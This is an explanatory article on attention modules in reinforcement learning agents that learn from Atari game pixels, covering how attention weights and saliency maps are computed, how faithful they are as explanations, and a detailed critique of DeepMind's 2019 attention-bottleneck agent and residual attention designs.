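# Attention in visual reinforcement learning agents and whether it explains what they do

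## What attention means in an agent that learns from pixels

Visual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from images how to act. The agent receives a picture of its surroundings, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward, such as points in a video game. Over millions of steps, training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Much of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s.

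Some of these agents contain an attention module, a part of the neural network that gives each region of the image a weight and passes on a mixture in which regions with higher weights count for more. Researchers can draw the weights over the screen as a heatmap, and they often present it as showing why the agent acted as it did. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2019) describes its method as producing "a faithful visualisation of the policy". Whether that description is accurate depends on what the weights do inside the network and on what the reader takes the heatmap to show.

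### From a frame to an action

An Atari screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a line-by-line guide to a popular training algorithm, describes how this image is usually prepared for the agent. The software keeps only the brightness of each pixel, shrinks the image to 84 by 84, and stacks the four most recent images, because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving.

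The stack then enters a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, which produces a grid of 20 by 20 positions. The second and third layers have 64 filters each and reduce the grid to 9 by 9 and then 7 by 7. The output is a feature map of 49 locations, each holding a vector of 64 numbers. Each location draws on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly a fifth of the shrunken picture, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily.

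An agent without attention joins all 3,136 numbers into one list, computes 512 features from them, and uses those features to produce two outputs. The first is the policy, which assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The second is the value estimate, a single number predicting the total future reward from the current situation. An attention module often sits between the feature map and these later layers.

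"Total future reward" has an exact meaning, the return. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common setting for Atari, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

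Their training method, actor-critic learning, compares the return with the value estimate. Suppose the network predicted 3 and the agent went on to collect 5. The difference of +2 is the advantage of the action it took, and the update makes that action more probable in similar situations. A negative advantage makes it less probable. In symbols, the network's parameters move in the direction

∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (Rₜ − V(sₜ))

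where π is the policy, V the value estimate, sₜ the situation and aₜ the action. A second term pulls the value estimate towards the observed return, and a third favours some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.

These updates reach every adjustable number in the network: the filters, the later layers and, if there is an attention module, the matrices that produce its weights. Nothing in the formula refers to regions of the screen. If attention settles on the ball, that is because weighting the ball's region helped the network predict return or choose better actions. Atari training also commonly replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1, as ICLR Blog Track notes. An agent trained this way cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones, so a map of its value estimate reflects scoring events more than the number of points scored.

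### Queries, keys and the softmax

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe a general form that fits most attention modules. The module multiplies the feature vector fᵢ at each location by two learned matrices to produce a key, kᵢ, and a value vector, vᵢ, which is unrelated to the agent's value estimate. Another part of the network supplies a query, q. In Mott and colleagues' 2019 Atari agent, for example, the queries come from a memory of earlier frames.

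The module scores each location by how well its key matches the query, often with a dot product, eᵢ = q · kᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the module outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

If three locations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers call this soft attention because every location keeps some weight, however small.

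The way these weights are computed limits what a heatmap of them can show. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, since only the differences between scores matter. The weights also sum to 1 on every frame, so the total is the same for an empty screen as for a crowded one. And a large weight does not guarantee a large contribution to the output. If the three value vectors were the single numbers 1, 1 and 20, the locations would contribute about 0.67, 0.24 and 1.8, and the one with the smallest weight would supply most of the output.

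Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a "direct indication" of how important a feature vector is relative to the others. The weights do give the proportions in which the vectors are mixed, but it is a hypothesis that they also indicate how important each vector is to the action the agent eventually takes.

### What "unsupervised" means here

For these agents, attention is called unsupervised when nobody has labelled the regions that matter. Reward can be the only training signal, as in the update above. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Loss is its own Reward* that in many tasks this signal comes late and rarely.

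Attention can also learn from a self-supervised loss, in which a program makes up the labels from the data. Shelhamer and colleagues put the difference compactly. Supervised learning minimises a loss L(f(x), y), where y is a label that somebody supplied. Self-supervised learning minimises L(f(x), s(x)), where s(x) is something computed from the input itself. In one of their Atari tasks the program swaps one frame in a short sequence for a frame from a nearby moment, and the network has to find the intruder. It succeeded 97.5% of the time in Pong, against 25% by chance. In another, the network infers which actions the agent took between frames. Such losses supply a signal at every step, rewarded or not, and pre-training on several of them together made later learning from reward about 1.3 times as data-efficient on average. (They reserve the word "unsupervised" for reconstructing the input,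 which is narrower than the usage for attention.)

The training signal affects what an attention map can mean. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes representations influenced by task rewards from reward-free ones, which reflect the dynamics and appearance of the environment. Some agents learn masks over the image from a self-supervised loss. A bright region in such a mask may help predict the next frame but have little to do with the agent's next action.

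Researchers can also teach an agent where to attend by using eye-tracking recordings of people playing games or operating robots, an approach that *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reviews. *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, adds a loss that pushes the policy's attention towards the operator's gaze. Real gaze led to higher success on every task than artificial targets, such as a bias towards the centre of the image, and results were best when the added loss had very little influence. If such an agent's attention resembles a person's, the training produced that resemblance, so it would need a different explanation in an agent trained without gaze data.

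### Attention weights and saliency maps

Attention weights are part of the computation that leads to the action. A researcher usually computes a saliency map afterwards, with a separate method, to estimate how much each part of the input affects an output. This works even if the agent has no attention module.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely cited version for games. They blur one small spot of the current frame, run the network again and measure how far its output moves:

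S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original input, I′ is the input with a soft blur centred on pixel (i, j), and u is the policy's logits, the raw scores that a final softmax converts into action probabilities. Repeating this every five pixels gives 256 blurred copies of each 80 by 80 frame. Using the value estimate instead of the logits in the same formula gives a second map, which can highlight quite different parts of the frame.

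If blurring a spot changes the logits of three actions from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0, the spot's score is 0.5. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. However, a blur that changed the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1 would score 1.5 even though it left every action probability unchanged.

There is decent evidence that the method finds regions that matter, at least when they matter a lot. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. A planted hint is about the easiest target to detect, though, so this result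 is weaker evidence for subtler readings of a map.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients instead of blurring. It takes the gradient of a chosen output, such as the logit of one action, with respect to each channel of a feature map and averages that gradient over all locations. It then sums the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. The method needs no retraining, but its map is only as fine as the feature map, which is 7 by 7 for the last layer of the Atari network above.

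Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that saliency methods are better than attention weights for finding which inputs mattered to a prediction. They write about language models, but the argument also applies to agents that learn from pixels. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each vector may already contain information from other parts of the input, whereas saliency methods typically account for the whole path from input to output. They also concede a weakness of methods that erase or cover part of the input: the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Blurring a patch of a Pong frame could change an agent's output for the same reason.

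The literature does not consistently distinguish "attention" from "saliency". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats attention mechanisms as one way of producing saliency maps and notes that any saliency map may also be called an "attention map". *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "attention" for saliency computed after the fact. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that their Pong agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle", although the agent had no attention module. It therefore helps to check how maps were computed before comparing them across papers.

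### Four claims that a heatmap may support

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong players open a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets behind the wall and scores repeatedly. Suppose a heatmap glows over a half-finished tunnel while the agent moves its paddle. Someone might conclude that:

- the network read information from this region;
- changing this region would change the action;
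- the agent represents the tunnel;
- the tunnel is the agent's reason for moving.

Attention weights are most relevant to the claim about what information the agent reads. Even for that claim, they are limited evidence, because the vector at each location blends a wide patch of pixels and the same information may reach the policy by other routes in the network.

Finding out whether a change would alter the agent's action requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see if behaviour follows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish altering pixels from altering the state of the game. Blurring the tunnel produces an image that would never appear in Breakout. Moving the tunnel within the game produces a valid screen and tests something closer to what people mean by a tunnel.

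To find out whether an agent represents an object, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact about the object from the network's internal activity. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) takes the correct answers from the console's 128 bytes of memory, where games store such things as the position of the ball. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, a point that *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) repeats from earlier work on probing.

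Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took both steps with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent sees a symbolic board, not pixels. Probes with only 160 parameters, trained on the agent's internal representations, predicted square by square where it would later walk and which way it would push boxes. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The researchers then steered the agent into different plans by altering these representations, which is evidence that the agent uses the plans and not only that probes can read them.

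A claim about the agent's reason requires more than any of this. The agent would have to represent the tunnel and use that representation to move the paddle, and simpler explanations, such as a habit of following the ball, would have to fail. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a falsifiable form: these things are salient, therefore the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, 40 also offered an explanation, and three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had such evidence.

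### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. For attention maps, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) ties faithfulness to whether a weight reflects its input's influence on the prediction, and plausibility to whether the map resembles human reasoning.

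An attention map that highlights the ball in Pong is plausible because a person would watch the ball, but that is not evidence that the map is faithful to how the agent works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. They also warn against treating an explanation as faithful because it helps users. For example, a text classifier's heatmap might highlight random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it works.

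The hint-pixel experiment contains both kinds of evidence. When Greydanus and colleagues showed videos of the agents to 31 students, 35.5% picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. With saliency maps added, 58.1% did. The increase is useful evidence about how the maps affect people's judgments. The case for the maps' faithfulness rests on the hints, because the researchers had planted them and knew which agents could exploit them.

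More recent work on image models suggests that the two qualities do not always occur together in practice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined models trained with guidance about what their explanations should highlight, in a setting with a known shortcut (a misleading cue that a model can exploit). More plausible explanations did not mean less reliance on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

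Attention maps can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a module that looks interpretable by design must pass the same tests as any method applied afterwards, but they think perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that hunting for a single counter-example to every method is unproductive. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. For a Breakout agent, that could mean trusting the map while the ball is falling towards the paddle and ignoring it while the ball is behind the wall.

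## Attention as a bottleneck between vision and policy

An attention map is a better guide to what an agent uses from the image when the attention module is a bottleneck, meaning that the layers choosing the action receive nothing from the image except the module's weighted sum. Researchers built Atari agents of this kind in 2015 and 2019 and ran several experiments to test how accurate the later agent's maps are.

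### The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) added attention to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), Google DeepMind's Atari agent. DQN estimates the return from each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, instead of using a separate policy.

The new agent sees one frame at each step, and its convolutional network turns the frame into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 256 numbers each. The agent also has a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next and learns what to keep there. A small attention network scores each location by combining its vector vᵢ with the LSTM's previous state h. Leaving out constant terms, the score is

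eᵢ = w · tanh(Avᵢ + Wh)

where w, A and W are learned. A softmax turns the 49 scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the vectors goes to the LSTM, from which the agent computes its action estimates. The LSTM therefore receives only 256 numbers about each frame.

Sorokin and colleagues also built a hard-attention version, which picks one of the 49 locations at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's vector. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through a random choice, so the attention network learns much as an actor-critic agent does, treating the choice of location as its action. To stabilize training, they passed on the soft weighted sum about half the time and initialized the convolutional layers from a trained soft-attention agent.

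The results were mixed. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for air, the soft version averaged 7,263 points, against 1,284 for DQN. In Gopher it averaged 5,356 against 1,976, and in Tutankham the two tied at 197. But it did worse in Space Invaders (650 against 916) and far worse in Breakout (11 against 241). Each figure is the best of 100 evaluations during training, which favours agents with erratic scores. An earlier recurrent agent without attention scored 72 in Breakout, so the LSTM probably accounts for part of the drop. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's training sequences were too short, but lengthening them from four steps to ten did not bring either version up to DQN's level. The hard version never learned to surface in Seaquest.

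The soft agent's attention maps look sensible. In Seaquest, the highlighted area covers the oxygen gauge and nearby enemies, then shifts to the submarine as it rises. In Breakout, it follows the ball. 5vision's *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2016), a short account by the same team, describes the weights as the relative importance of each area for the decision at that moment. Neither account tests whether the weights measure that importance. The Breakout result is a good reason to test it, since the agent scored only 11 points even though its attention seemed to follow the ball.

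### How the 2019 agent reads a frame

Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind built a bottleneck with a finer grid, four sets of attention weights and explicit information about position (*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, 2019).

The agent receives the full colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels, which convolutional layers reduce to a grid of 27 by 20 cells. (The main text mentions three such layers, but the appendix lists two, with strides of four and two, which produce a grid of this size.) The grid then passes through a convolutional LSTM, whose state is also a grid, so it can keep a separate record for each part of the screen. The LSTM outputs 128 numbers for each of the 540 cells.

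The attention module splits these 128 numbers into a key of 8 and a value vector of 120. To both it appends the same 64 numbers, the spatial basis, which encode where the cell is. Each key then has 72 numbers and each value vector 184. The spatial basis consists of fixed waves of different frequencies, multiplied together. One kind of entry, for the cell in row i and column j, is

S(i, j) = cos(πui / 27) · cos(πvj / 20)

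where u and v set the frequencies down and across the grid. Other entries use sines. With four cosines and four sines in each direction, there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations.

The queries come from a second LSTM, which also produces the policy and the value estimate. A small three-layer network Q converts that LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each:

q¹, q², q³, q⁴ = Q(sₜ₋₁)

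Each query has its own attention map and its own output, and Mott and colleagues call the whole arrangement for one query an attention head. For head n, the score of each cell is again the dot product of the query with the cell's key:

eⁿ(i, j) = qⁿ · K(i, j)

A softmax over the whole grid turns the scores into weights Aⁿ, which the module uses to sum the value vectors:

aⁿ = Σ Aⁿ(i, j) V(i, j)

The sum runs over all 540 cells. Mott and colleagues call aⁿ an answer. Another small network combines the four answers with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and passes the result to the policy LSTM. Everything the agent learns from the current frame has to fit into those answers. The grid holds 64,800 numbers of visual content (120 for each of the 540 cells), and the four answers together hold 480, plus 256 numbers about position.

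Without the spatial basis, the summation would discard all information about position, so an enemy in the top left corner and an identical enemy in the bottom right would give the same answer. With the basis attached, the answer also contains the average of the waves at the attended cells, and the network can work out the location from that. For example, one wave running down the grid is cos(πi / 27), where i is the row number, counted from 0. If all the attention is on row 9, the wave's value in the answer is 0.5, and a network could learn that 0.5 means row 9.

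Attending to two places at once makes this harder. If half the weight is on row 0 and half on row 18, the average is (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, the same as for a single object between rows 11 and 12, where there may be nothing. A wave of twice the frequency separates the two cases, since it averages 0.25 for the pair and −0.875 for the single object. But with many objects and broad weights, the averages become harder to interpret. Mott and colleagues describe the sum as a severe bottleneck that forces the agent to arrange its attention so that information does not blur.

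They describe the attention as top-down because the queries depend on the agent's internal state from the previous step, not on the current frame. When a new enemy appears, the query cannot yet have changed in response, so only the keys can draw attention to it.

### The "what" and "where" parts of a query

A dot product is a sum, so each score divides exactly into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on position:

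e(i, j) = what(i, j) + where(i, j)

The "what" part multiplies the first 8 numbers of the query by the 8 content numbers in the key, and the "where" part multiplies the remaining 64 by the spatial basis. A query whose last 64 numbers are zero picks out cells by their content, wherever they are, and the agent can read the object's position from the answer. If the first 8 numbers are zero, the query picks out a fixed area of the grid, and the agent can read what is there. Queries can also mix the two, for example to find enemies in the top left corner. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the two scores, so their effects on the attention weight multiply. If two enemies match the "what" part equally well but one has a "where" score higher by 2, that enemy gets about 7.4 times the weight.

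When the "where" part dominates, the bright area of the heatmap would be in the same place whatever the screen showed. If a ball happens to be there, the heatmap looks just like one from a head that responds to the ball's appearance.

Mott and colleagues coloured the maps to show which part contributed more, with red for "what", blue for "where" and white for an even balance. The colours are strongest where one part contributes more than ten times as much as the other to the unnormalised weight, and they fade where the attention weight is small. In Enduro, a racing game, one head scanned the horizon with a mixed query. When a car appeared, the head began to track it and the query shifted towards "what". Another head used a mostly "where" query and covered the road just ahead of the player. A third mostly tracked the player's car and the score by their content.

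The colouring can be misleading because the softmax depends only on differences in score between cells. Suppose that three cells have "what" scores of 5, 5 and 5 and "where" scores of 0, 2 and 0. The "what" scores are equal, so position alone determines the weights, and the middle cell gets about 79% of the attention. Yet its "what" score exceeds its "where" score by 3, which is above the ten-fold limit (a difference of about 2.3), so the map would colour it strongly red. Comparing how much each score varies across the grid would avoid this.

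### Scanning ahead and trip-wires

Across the games, the heads most often attended to the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score. Mott and colleagues also found two other, more complex patterns by watching the attention maps change during play.

"Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents" describes one attention pattern as forward planning or scanning. In Ms. Pacman and Alien, both top-down maze games, the bright area of the attention map extends from the character along the corridors, as though following possible routes. When it meets a ghost, another route appears or the character changes course. The bright path bends with the corridors, which makes it more striking than a glow around the character would be. But this doesn't establish that the agent compares routes and picks one. An agent that had only learned to check nearby corridors for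 ghosts, and to turn away when it found one, could produce much the same pictures.

The other pattern is the trip-wire, a spot of attention some distance from the player where an arriving object seems to trigger an action. In Space Invaders, one such spot stays on each side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crosses one, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, attention is broad while the ball is far away, then narrows to a line on the ball's path. Once the ball crosses that line, the paddle moves towards the ball.

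Attention maps can reveal trip-wires, which blur-based saliency may miss. While the spot is empty, blurring it hardly changes the image, so the saliency there will be low. The attention map still shows that the agent is drawing information from that spot, and the fact that it is empty may be what keeps the ship where it is. Mott and colleagues argue more generally that saliency methods cannot reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame.

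However, the word "trip-wire" implies that a bullet crossing the spot causes the move. The agent might instead dodge any bullet that comes close, with its attention near the ship because that is where bullets matter. Testing whether the agent also dodges bullets that pass just outside the bright spot, but equally near the ship, would help distinguish these explanations. Mott and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the trip-wire is best treated as a good hypothesis.

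### Does the bottleneck cost performance?

An agent that is easy to inspect is of limited use if it plays badly. Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's level. The attention agent's median score was 407.1%. A feedforward agent with a deeper convolutional network but no attention or memory had a median of 284.5%, and the same network with an LSTM had a median of 45.0%.

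The attention agent looks better in these medians than in the individual games. It scored higher than the feedforward agent in 26 games, lower in 26 and the same in five. The LSTM baseline is a poor comparison because it barely learned several games that the feedforward agent played well. In Pong, for example, the LSTM agent reached 2.0% and the feedforward agent 118.1%. The bottleneck seems to do no harm on average but to change which games the agent can learn.

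In some games, the attention agent did far worse than the feedforward agent. It scored 12.3% against 5,885.2% in Chopper Command, and 2.1% against 151.9% in Battle Zone, even though Battle Zone was one of the six games used to choose the training settings. A reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's page for *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) asked how this could happen, since the agent could always fall back on giving every cell equal weight. In their reply to the reviewers, Mott and colleagues explained that equal weights would average the whole screen into one vector and lose local detail. They also suspected a credit assignment problem, because the agent must already be attending to the right place before it can learn from a reward that the place matters. If so, an agent whose early attention settles in an unhelpful place may have trouble correcting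 it.

To find out whether top-down queries matter, the researchers trained two altered agents on seven games. In one, the four queries were learned but stayed the same at every step. The other had no queries, and each cell's weight depended on the length (L2 norm) of its key vector. In both, the vision network alone controlled where attention went, so attention was bottom-up.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | Length of key |
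|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median score is 541.1% with top-down queries and about 275% for both bottom-up versions. Mott and colleagues report significant drops in six of the seven games, but their figures show a tie in Enduro, which is also the median game for both bottom-up agents. In the five games where top-down queries did better, the scores were about one and a half to six times as high.

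The exception is Seaquest, where the agent with fixed queries scored 1,435.9% and the top-down agent scored 28.2%. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. If that were the reason, the other bottom-up agent should also have done well, but it scored only 49.4%. In the main comparison, the top-down agent scored 546.5% in the same game, about nineteen times as much. This gap between two results for the same design suggests that luck in training has a large effect on scores, at least in Seaquest, which makes the smaller differences in the table less certain too.

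Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the altered agents' queries differ from the original's in two ways, since they carry no information about the state of the task and cannot change over time. The reviewer proposed an agent with a learned attention mask for each time step, which would vary over time without depending on the task. Mott and colleagues replied that the convolutional LSTM already lets both bottom-up agents vary their attention over time, so what they lack must be information about the task as a whole. That is plausible, but the convolutional LSTM passes information only between neighbouring cells, so relying on it is a weak substitute for the proposed test. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended accepting the paper and asked for some of the reviewer's experiments.

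### Three checks on the maps

Good scores are no evidence that the maps are accurate, and Mott and colleagues ran three further checks on that.

A cell with very little weight looks black on the attention map, but the map has 540 cells, and many small weights can add up. If the brightest cell had a weight of 0.1 and 500 others had 0.001 each, those 500 would together supply half of the weighted sum. To check whether the agents relied on these dim cells, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and let the trained agents play without further training. Over 15 runs per condition, the agents kept 88% of their score in Breakout (with an uncertainty of 11 points), 89% in Ms. Pacman (13), 116% in Seaquest (29) and 98% in Space Invaders (12).

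The agents can play about as well without the dim cells, which is good evidence that these cells don't supply much of the information the agents use. However, the uncertainties are wide enough to allow a loss of about a fifth in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The test is also much less demanding for some heads than for others. In the frames that Mott and colleagues examined, some heads had sharp peaks, while others spread their weights widely. If a head's weights all lay between 0.001 and 0.003, none would fall below a tenth of the maximum, so the test would change nothing. Mott and colleagues add that a broad head need not lose detail, because the network can store different information in different channels of the value vectors. A head with a diffuse map can therefore pass on specific information that the map doesn't show. The test also removes only the dim cells, so it can't show which of the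 bright ones the agent needs.

To check the agent's behaviour, the researchers pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image. It came in from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot could not destroy it. The agent then turned back and fired again. One NeurIPS reviewer found this "extremely convincing".

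The agent turned and fired when a fish was pasted into the image, which is convincing evidence that it responds to fish as they appear and has not just memorised a sequence of moves. The bottleneck strengthens this evidence somewhat, because the agent could only have learned about the fish through the answers. But pasting in a fish changes both the image and the attention map. An agent without an attention module might well have reacted the same way, so the reaction alone does not show that the bright area over the fish was responsible. A more direct test would keep the fish on the screen and set the attention weights over it to zero. If the agent then ignored the fish, there would be much stronger evidence linking the map to the shot.

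The remaining check compares the attention maps with blur-based saliency. The researchers let a trained agent play more than 200 normal frames, then computed saliency maps of the last frame for the action probabilities (not the logits) and for the value estimate. In Ms. Pacman, the area that affected the policy matched the bright area of one head's attention map, while the area that affected the value estimate matched that of another head, which extended further ahead through the maze. Saliency adds information here because the four attention maps alone don't show which output each head influences.

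The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone. However, Mott and colleagues judged the agreement by eye, without measuring overlap, and illustrated it with one game. They found that the feedforward agent's policy depended mostly on the area right around the character, while its value estimate depended mostly on the displayed score. The attention agent's longer paths may therefore be a product of the bottleneck, and an ordinary Ms. Pacman agent may not look ahead in the same way.

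### What can get past the map

All visual information must pass through the attention module, but it may do so at a different place or time than the attention map indicates.

A bright cell in the attention map only roughly locates what the network attends to, because each cell already mixes information from its surroundings. The cells are only eight pixels apart, but with the layer sizes in the appendix, each cell of the convolutional output covers 20 by 20 pixels. The convolutional LSTM then combines each cell with its eight neighbours, which widens the area to 36 by 36 pixels. A bright cell next to an enemy may therefore be one the network uses to represent the enemy.

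At each step, the convolutional LSTM also combines the new input with its previous state, including that of neighbouring cells, so information can move one cell further each time. After 26 steps, something that appeared in the top row could in principle influence a cell in the bottom row. Nobody has shown that trained agents move information that far, and doing so may be of little use. But a bright cell in the attention map can hold a record of what was there, or nearby, several steps ago, and the map doesn't distinguish this from what is there now.

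The policy LSTM raises a similar problem on the other side of the bottleneck. Its state, a list of 256 numbers, carries over from each step to the next, so an action can depend on something the agent read earlier and no longer attends to. For example, the agent might read the oxygen gauge in Seaquest and then spend the next 20 steps steering to the surface. The attention maps for those steps might show only the submarine and nearby fish, while the information that led the agent to surface would be in the LSTM's state. Mott and colleagues trained the agent on sequences of 50 steps and repeated each action for four frames, so training could directly reward it for using information up to 200 frames old, or more than three seconds of play. The previous action and reward also reach the policy without passing through attention.

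The blur test cannot rule this out because it alters only the last of more than 200 frames and leaves intact whatever the agent remembers from the others. A fuller account of one action would also need the maps from the preceding steps and a way to find out which earlier readings still mattered. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

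### Attempts to re-examine the agent

There is little independent evidence about this agent. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented it for a NeurIPS challenge on reproducing published work. Lovering's description matches the original in most respects, though it mentions only cosines in the spatial basis. Lovering calls the effort "mostly an exercise in torch indexing" (torch is a programming library) and reports no scores. The reimplementation therefore shows that the published description is detailed enough to program from, but doesn't test the results.

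Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, re-examined the videos Mott and colleagues had published for their agent. They found that the bright areas were often displaced from the objects they seemed to belong to. In Space Invaders, one head's attention to the enemies was too far up and to the left, and another's was too far down and to the left. Each head's role also varied between games. The player's character appeared in the third head's map in Space Invaders but in the first head's map in Riverraid.

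They could not make sense of the attention maps in four games. Their companion page, *Pay Attention to Windows*, describes the attention there as "generated almost randomly" and gives the agent's scores as 743.6% in Boxing, 643.9% in Crazy Climber, 64.1% in Ice Hockey and 12.3% in Chopper Command. The agent had hardly learned Chopper Command, which easily explains its attention in that game. The near-random attention is harder to dismiss in Boxing and Crazy Climber, where the agent played far better than a person and so must have been getting useful information from somewhere.

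These are judgements by eye from researchers who were proposing a rival method and did not retrain the agent. Pham and Cangelosi blame the convolutional network's overlapping filters, which blur the relation between cells and pixels. The vision network's memory could also contribute, by storing what the agent needs in cells that look unimportant to a viewer. In either case, the weights would still record exactly which cells the agent drew on, but it would be hard to know what those cells contained. One way to find out would be to probe the cells of a trained Boxing agent for the positions of the two boxers. Pham and Cangelosi note that the original agent has no open-source code, and without scores it is hard to know whether Lovering's version would be a fair replacement.

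## Residual, dual and graph-LSTM attention modules

Many attention modules have a way round them. A residual connection adds a module's input x to whatever the module computes from it, f(x), so that the next layer receives

x + f(x)

Residual connections make deep networks easier to train. A module that has learned nothing useful can output zeros and leave the features unchanged. But if the attention weights are inside the residual branch f, they control only part of what later layers receive. In the bottleneck agent of Mott and colleagues, by contrast, the policy receives image information only through the attention weights.

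Computer vision researchers designed several well-known attention modules with a residual path, mostly for classifying images or labelling their parts. Few of these modules have been used in reinforcement learning agents. The best-documented case is Manchin and colleagues' Atari agent, which has a residual path in only some versions.

### Residual attention

*Residual Attention Network for Image Classification* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier built from modules with two branches. The trunk branch computes features F(x), as an ordinary convolutional network would. The mask branch shrinks the feature map, so that each location draws on a large part of the image, and then enlarges it again. A sigmoid function, σ(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e)), then turns each value into a number between 0 and 1, which gives a mask M(x) of the same size as the features.

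The simplest way to apply the mask is to multiply:

H = M(x) · F(x)

Wang and colleagues used this instead:

H = (1 + M(x)) · F(x)

A mask value of 0 now leaves a feature unchanged, and a value of 1 doubles it. The added 1 matters because the network stacks many modules. Twelve plain masks of 0.5 in a row would shrink a feature to 1/4,096 of its size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding the 1 lowered the error from 5.89% to 5.52% with three modules and from 7.18% to 4.31% with twelve.

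Wang and colleagues write that their design gives features "the ability to bypass soft mask branch", which weakens the mask's ability to select. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a classifier, but it matters when someone reads the mask as an explanation, because the module passes on features from the brightest places on the map at most twice as strongly as those from the darkest.

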